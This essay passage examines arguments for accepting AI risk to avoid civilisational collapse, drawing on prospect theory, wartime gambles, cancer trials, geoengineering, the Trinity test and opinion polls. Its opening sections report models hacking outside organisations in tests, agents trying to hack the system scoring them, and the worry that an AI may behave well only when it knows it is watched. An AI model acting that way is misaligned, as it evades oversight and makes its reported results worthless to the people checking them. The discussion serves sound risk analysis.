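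The number of disclosed incidents is a poor guide to the trend, because more disclosures could mean either that models are behaving worse or that companies are looking harder. Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed during the summer and autumn that their models had hacked outside organisations in tests. Google's incidents happened in May, but it disclosed them only in September, after a newspaper asked. Anthropic found its own by reviewing 141,000 test runs. The decision to stop GPT-6.1 Astra is also ambiguous. This newer model behaved badly enough to worry its makers, but their tests detected the behaviour before the public could use it.

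2026 is a poor test of k, mainly because the companies didn't wait. They spent most of the year making their AI more capable, so new dangers appeared while researchers were dealing with old ones. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. If safety research continued at its old speed, about half as much would be done by the time each new level of capability arrived. An incident under those conditions doesn't show that a real delay would be useless.

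The most hopeful reason to expect a high k is that AI might also speed up safety research. If safety and capability research both doubled in speed, though, researchers would have done the same amount of safety work by the time a given capability arrived as they would have without the speedup. Rules that let a new model work on safety before capability, such as Anthropic's 14-day period, could increase that amount. Lifland calls the companies' plans for automated safety research "nebulous" and does not expect them to make superintelligence safe within a year or two.

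Automated safety research would be hard to check. AI makes the fastest progress on tasks whose results a program can score, and in the Hugging Face incident the agents tried to hack the system that was scoring them. An AI that did the same while researching safety could report excellent results that were worthless. People would have to check its findings by a method it couldn't interfere with, which takes time even if the research itself is very fast.

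### From these systems to superintelligence

Amodei objects to treating the AI risk as a fixed chance of disaster. The risk depends on how carefully people build AI and how well societies govern it, and he thinks good choices could make it very small. This is a strong argument against accepting a high risk while safer ways of building AI remain available. But a government deciding today has to base its estimate of the risk on how companies will actually behave, including those under the most pressure to hurry, rather than assume that everyone will choose well.

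The incidents of 2026 show that several companies failed to contain systems they were testing, and that some of those systems pursued a task by means nobody had authorised. They don't establish how likely a superintelligence would be to cause an existential catastrophe. The damage was limited, people regained control, and engineers could study what had gone wrong. A superintelligence might be dangerous precisely because none of this would be possible. Hundreds of failures that people brought under control might show only that today's systems are too weak to prevent people from stopping them.

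A good record would also be hard to interpret. An AI that behaves well because it shares its developers' goals looks the same from outside as one that behaves well because it knows they are watching. Tests can distinguish the two only if the AI can't tell that it is being tested, and more capable systems may be better at telling.

The evidence should still change people's estimates of the AI risk a little. Suppose someone thinks the risk from superintelligence is equally likely to be 50% or 5%. They also think incidents like those of 2026 had a 90% chance of happening if the risk is 50%, and a 60% chance if it is 5%, since careless companies can have accidents even if superintelligence is easy to control. The incidents should raise their estimate from 27.5% to 32%. Someone who thought the incidents equally likely in both cases shouldn't change their estimate.

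## Experiments and past cases of last-resort choice

People can misjudge the gamble on AI even if their estimates of the risks from collapse and from AI are sound. Experiments show that many people choose differently when the alternative to a gamble is a certain loss, which is how the collapse argument describes a future without AI.

### Certain losses and bad gambles

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published a study in which students and university staff made imaginary choices about money. Four of those choices bear on the collapse argument. The sums are in Israeli pounds, and a typical Israeli household then had an income of about 3,000 a month.

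| Safer option | Gamble | Share choosing the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Gain 3,000 for certain | 80% chance of gaining 4,000 | 20% |
| Lose 3,000 for certain | 80% chance of losing 4,000 | 92% |
| 25% chance of losing 3,000 | 20% chance of losing 4,000 | 42% |
| Lose 5 for certain | 0.1% chance of losing 5,000 | 17% |

The gamble in the second row loses 3,200 on average, 200 more than the certain loss, yet 92% chose it. The third row is the same choice with both probabilities divided by four, and most people then preferred the smaller possible loss. So the gamble had been attractive largely because the alternative was a certain loss. But in the fourth row, most people accepted a certain loss of 5 to avoid a tiny chance of losing 5,000.

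*Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* describes a 2019 repeat of the experiment with 4,098 people in 19 countries. The researchers used 17 of the original questions. The sums were again imaginary, but adjusted to local incomes. The results matched for 94% of the questions, though about three-quarters of the effects were smaller than in 1979. The contrast between the first two rows appeared in every country. In the third row, 51% of people chose the gamble.

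Kahneman and Tversky built *prospect theory* on these results. In their 1992 version, a typical person treats a loss of size x as if it were x^0.88, and gives a probability p of loss the weight

w(p) = p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69).

A 5% chance of loss then counts as about 11% and a 95% chance as 85%, but a certain loss counts in full. If we assume that whenever AI goes well, it prevents the collapse, we can use the formula to predict what AI risk a typical person would accept.

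| Severity ratio (s) | Collapse certain: break-even risk | Collapse certain: predicted limit | Collapse 95% likely: break-even risk | Collapse 95% likely: predicted limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80% | 93% | 76% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 64% | 48% | 51% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 18% | 19% | 14% |

If collapse is half as bad as an AI catastrophe, calling a 95% chance of collapse "certain" raises the break-even risk by only 2.5 percentage points, but it raises the risk that a typical person would accept by about 13. People are most likely to accept too much AI risk when they see collapse as both certain and nearly as bad as extinction, and Bach's "per default, we are dead" suggests both. If they see collapse as fairly mild, this tendency disappears or reverses. These predictions are only suggestive, because Kahneman and Tversky fitted the formula to choices about money, not the end of civilisation.

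The same choice can also look like a loss or a gain depending on how it is described. Kahneman and Tversky told one group to imagine receiving 1,000 pounds, then offered them either another 500 for certain or an even chance of another 1,000. Only 16% gambled. A second group imagined receiving 2,000, then chose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000, and 69% gambled. Both groups were choosing between a certain 1,500 and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. Similarly, a collapse with a severity ratio of 0.2 can be described as certain to destroy a fifth of the future's value or certain to preserve the other four-fifths. The first description makes people want to escape the loss, and the second makes them want to protect what they have.

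None of this refutes the collapse argument. Someone who prefers an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 4,000 is not making a mistake, and the gamble on AI is similar if collapse is certain, AI would prevent it, and the two disasters are equally bad. Critics can be biased too, because anyone who thinks of the present as safe may reject a good gamble, as most people did in the first row. A sensible precaution is to describe the choice both ways and distrust any answer that changes.

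### Leaders with nothing left to lose

A leader who expects to lose office or a war may take a risk that is bad for the country. Political scientists call this *gambling for resurrection*, a phrase that George Downs and David Rocke applied to war in 1994. In an invented example, a country would lose 20 units by making peace, and its leader would lose his job. If he fights on, there is a 10% chance of a victory in which the country loses nothing and he stays in office, and a 90% chance of a defeat in which the country loses 60 units. Fighting on raises the country's expected loss from 20 to 54 units, but also raises the leader's chance of staying in office from zero to 10%. He could choose war without any psychological bias, because a terrible defeat is no worse for him personally than a mild one.

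The political scientist Hein Goemans has used this reasoning to explain why Germany's rulers fought on in the First World War when their prospects were poor. In January 1917 they decided to let submarines sink merchant ships without warning. The navy promised that Britain would give in within about five months, and the government accepted that the United States would probably enter the war. The United States entered in April, and Britain kept fighting. Meanwhile, a revolution had overthrown the Tsar in March, and Russia, one of Germany's main enemies, left the war a year later. Germany's rulers could not have known this in January, but if they had waited two or three months, their position would have looked much less desperate.

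Evidence from larger numbers of leaders is mixed. Brett Ashley Leeds and David Davis studied 18 industrial democracies from 1952 to 1988 and found little sign that politically vulnerable leaders started more international disputes. Giacomo Chiozza and Goemans reported in 2003 that leaders at greater risk of losing office were less likely to start a crisis. To explain this, they proposed in a 2011 book that leaders who expect to leave office in an ordinary way, such as by losing an election, have a comfortable retirement to protect, while those who expect a coup or revolution have little to lose by fighting.

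This evidence gives only limited support to the fear that AI developers will gamble because they are losing a race. The head of a failing company usually stays rich and free, and an AI catastrophe would kill him along with everyone else. Governments that fear conquest are more like the leaders who do gamble.

### What dying patients accept

Patients considering early-stage cancer trials face a real version of the choice in Bostrom's surgery comparison. A *phase 1* trial mainly tests what dose of a new drug people can tolerate, and most patients in these trials have run out of effective standard treatments.

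In 2022, Dai Chihara and colleagues reviewed 465 such trials sponsored by the US National Cancer Institute, with nearly 14,000 patients. The treatment killed about 0.7% of patients. Tumours shrank substantially in about 10% of patients in the 2000–2005 trials and 18% in the 2013–2019 trials. At the later rate, about 25 patients had this response for every one the treatment killed. But many patients who respond still die of their cancer.

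Patients expect far more than this. In a study of 30 patients published in 2000 by Jonathan Cheng and colleagues, patients put their chance of benefit at about 60% on average, while their doctors put it at about 24%. Neal Meropol and colleagues surveyed 328 patients and 48 doctors and also found that patients expected more benefit than their doctors did. The patients expected more side effects too, so they were not simply ignoring the dangers. Some of the optimism may express hope, since a patient who says "60%" may mean that she intends to fight.

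Even patients who are realistic about their chances might enrol in a clinical trial. In 1990 Maurice Slevin and colleagues asked cancer patients and healthy people what chance of cure would make a very unpleasant course of chemotherapy worthwhile. The typical patient would have accepted it for a 1% chance, while the typical healthy person wanted 50%. Fear of death may distort patients' judgement, or healthy people may fail to imagine having no better option. Defenders of the gamble on AI offer the second explanation for their critics' views.

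The medical case is much stronger than the case for AI, however. Doctors know how long patients with a particular cancer usually live because they have treated thousands of them, but nobody has comparable records for industrial civilisations. Trials also increase the dose in stages. In one common design, three patients receive each dose, and the doctors stop increasing it if too many suffer severe side effects. If a dose proves disastrous, doctors can use what they learn to treat the next patient, whereas an AI catastrophe would leave no chance to try again.

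### Solar geoengineering as the lesser evil

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, as with the particles that Baum discusses. The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen made research on it more respectable in 2006, when he proposed studying it as a possible last resort because governments were failing to cut emissions. In a 2010 essay, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner sets out the usual argument for research, which is that if emissions stay too high, people may one day have to choose between catastrophic warming and geoengineering. According to this argument, geoengineering would be the lesser evil, so researchers should start preparing it now.

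Gardiner makes several objections, most of which apply to the collapse argument too:

- The choice leaves out other ways to prepare for a climate emergency, such as helping poor countries adapt or arranging to take in refugees.
- The people who call the emergency unavoidable are often citizens of the countries causing it. They can still cut emissions, and the argument gives them an excuse not to.
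- If politics is too weak to cut emissions, it may also be too weak to manage the planet's temperature fairly and safely.
- Choosing the lesser evil may still be a serious wrong, especially for those who helped create the situation, and they may owe compensation to the people it harms.

Defenders of research reply that future people will have to choose from whatever options they have, however badly earlier generations behaved, so withholding a remedy would punish the wrong people. Research might also show, before an emergency, that geoengineering is too dangerous to use. There is some evidence against the fear that a possible remedy will weaken efforts to cut emissions. In a German experiment that Christine Merk and colleagues published in 2016, people who learned about injecting particles into the atmosphere bought more carbon offsets than people who did not. But individual purchases are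 weak evidence about governments, which face pressure from fossil fuel companies.

The replies defend research successfully, but deployment much less so. They support studying how to build a safe AI, and perhaps preparing to use one in an emergency, but not launching a dangerous AI before the emergency arrives, unless waiting would make a launch impossible or too late. Gardiner's second objection also applies especially strongly to AI developers who take part in the race while saying it can't be stopped.

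Two geoengineering projects took opposite approaches to consent. In 2021 a Harvard team planned to fly a balloon over northern Sweden to test equipment, without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents an indigenous people of the region, objected along with several environmental groups. The flight posed almost no physical danger, so the objection was mainly to where the research might lead and who would control it. The team's advisory committee recommended postponing the flight, and Harvard ended the project in 2024 without having flown the balloon. In 2022 a small American company released balloons containing sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking anyone, and the Mexican government then announced that it would ban such experiments.

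### The Trinity test

Häggström finds one precedent for risking everything on Earth. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist working on the American atomic bomb, suggested that an explosion might set off a nuclear reaction in the air and burn the whole atmosphere. His colleague Hans Bethe soon concluded that this could not happen. The first bomb test, Trinity, went ahead in New Mexico in July 1945.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the detailed calculation in a report. A bomb might heat the surrounding air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse and release energy. The reaction could spread only if fusion produced energy faster than the hot air lost it as radiation. The three physicists made assumptions that greatly favoured fusion and still found that the losses were larger at every temperature. At the narrowest margin, the losses were about 1.6 times the energy produced. This occurred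 at roughly 100 billion degrees, about a thousand times hotter than the centre of an atomic explosion.

They were less certain about the assumptions. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse at such temperatures, and the report ended by recommending more work because the argument was complex and lacked "satisfactory experimental foundations". Häggström objects that the project went ahead with the test anyway. But the report is dated 1946, so the officials who approved Trinity had not seen its final wording. They relied on Bethe's work and other wartime calculations that reached the same conclusion.

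Those calculations were right, but expert calculations about bombs were sometimes wrong. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, which exploded with about two and a half times the expected force. Its designers, who were among the best physicists in the world, had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg warn about this kind of hidden error.

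Arthur Compton, one of the project's scientific leaders, later recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to take a chance of ending humanity. After interviewing him, the novelist Pearl Buck reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had exceeded about three in a million. Bethe denied that there had ever been a real chance of this, so the figure may have been only a rule of thumb. Taken literally, it implies an extremely low severity ratio. If defeat without the bomb had been 10% likely and the bomb had been certain to prevent it, this limit would mean that defeat was only 0.003% as bad as extinction. Aaronson's 2% is more than 6,000 times higher than Compton's limit.

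The reason for building the bomb also changed before the test. Many of the scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would build one first. Joseph Rotblat left the project in late 1944 after learning that Germany had no serious programme, but few others followed. Germany surrendered two months before Trinity, and the test went ahead because the United States was still fighting Japan. This is a warning for defenders of the gamble on AI, because a project started in response to one emergency can easily continue after that emergency ends.

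Häggström compares Trinity with OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. The company's report concluded that the model probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources without human help, but that further research was needed. The physicists had used similar wording, but their argument was better because they could calculate how far their bomb was from the dangerous conditions. AI researchers have no accepted theory for calculating such a margin.

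### Who may accept the risk

Trinity's planners did not ask the public or warn the families living downwind, whose land received fallout. A cancer patient can refuse a trial or leave it, and she is entitled to take a risk her doctor would not, because the life at stake is mainly her own. An AI developer would be choosing for everyone else too, including people who think civilisation will survive without AI and people who would rather face collapse than the risk from AI.

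*Informed consent*, the medical rule that a patient must understand a treatment and agree to it, is hard to extend to such decisions. Häggström concedes that giving everyone a veto would stop all large projects. He draws on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who argues that informed consent includes a right to opt out. Even if only one person in a million objected to an AI launch, there would be about 8,000 vetoes. But Hansson thinks it would be misleading to call a procedure informed consent if a majority can overrule the objectors.

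A veto would also force the baseline on people who want AI to rescue them from it. When every option puts unwilling people at risk, people have to choose through some collective procedure.

Häggström calls for democratic consent, which would require elections with AI risk at the centre of the campaigns. He thinks public consent would be necessary even if AI were certain not to cause a catastrophe, because AI could still transform work and much of society. He also thinks developers should have to show that a system's risk is small before releasing it. Hansson has proposed that people may be exposed to a risk only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. By that standard, a company would have to show that the people it endangers would share in the benefits, not just that total benefits exceed total harm.

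Neither proposal is easy to apply to the whole world. An American election gives no vote to people in India or Nigeria, and no election includes future generations. Consent also depends on honest information about what would happen otherwise. If a doctor tells a patient with years to live that she has only a month, her agreement to a desperate operation is not informed consent. Similarly, a vote to accept a high AI risk would mean little if its supporters had presented a disputed forecast of collapse to the public as certain.

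### What the public would accept

Recent polls show that most Americans want caution, but these polls come closer to measuring policy preferences than how much risk people would accept.

The strongest result comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. Its *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that 64% of adults wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, and that 73% wanted slow, heavily regulated development. Around half expected AI companies to move quickly with few safeguards instead. Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 adults for the poll in September and October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025).

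Taken literally, "proven safe" allows no risk, but a similar share of respondents wanted AI regulated like medicines, with extensive testing before release. Regulators approve medicines with known dangers if the benefits are large enough, so many of those who supported a pause may accept some risk from AI after careful tests.

In a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, a majority preferred measures to make AI safe to deploy over an outright ban or no rules (AI Policy Institute, *AI Safety Majority Report*, 2026). This fits the earlier poll, since a pause that ends when AI is safe is not a permanent ban. Quinnipiac University, which does not campaign on AI, also found more concern than excitement about the technology in March (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

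Many people also think the danger is large. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters ranked AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely left AI out of their top two. They may be resigned to it, think it far off, or not have meant "likely" very seriously, so their answers don't show that they consent to the risk.

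None of these results show how much AI risk people would accept to avoid a collapse. A survey on that would have to state the chance of collapse, its date and how many people would survive, and offer the option of waiting. It should also describe the same choice as a loss to some respondents and as a gain to others, because the wording alone could change many answers. It would also need to include people outside the United States, since Americans are only about 4% of those who would bear the risk.
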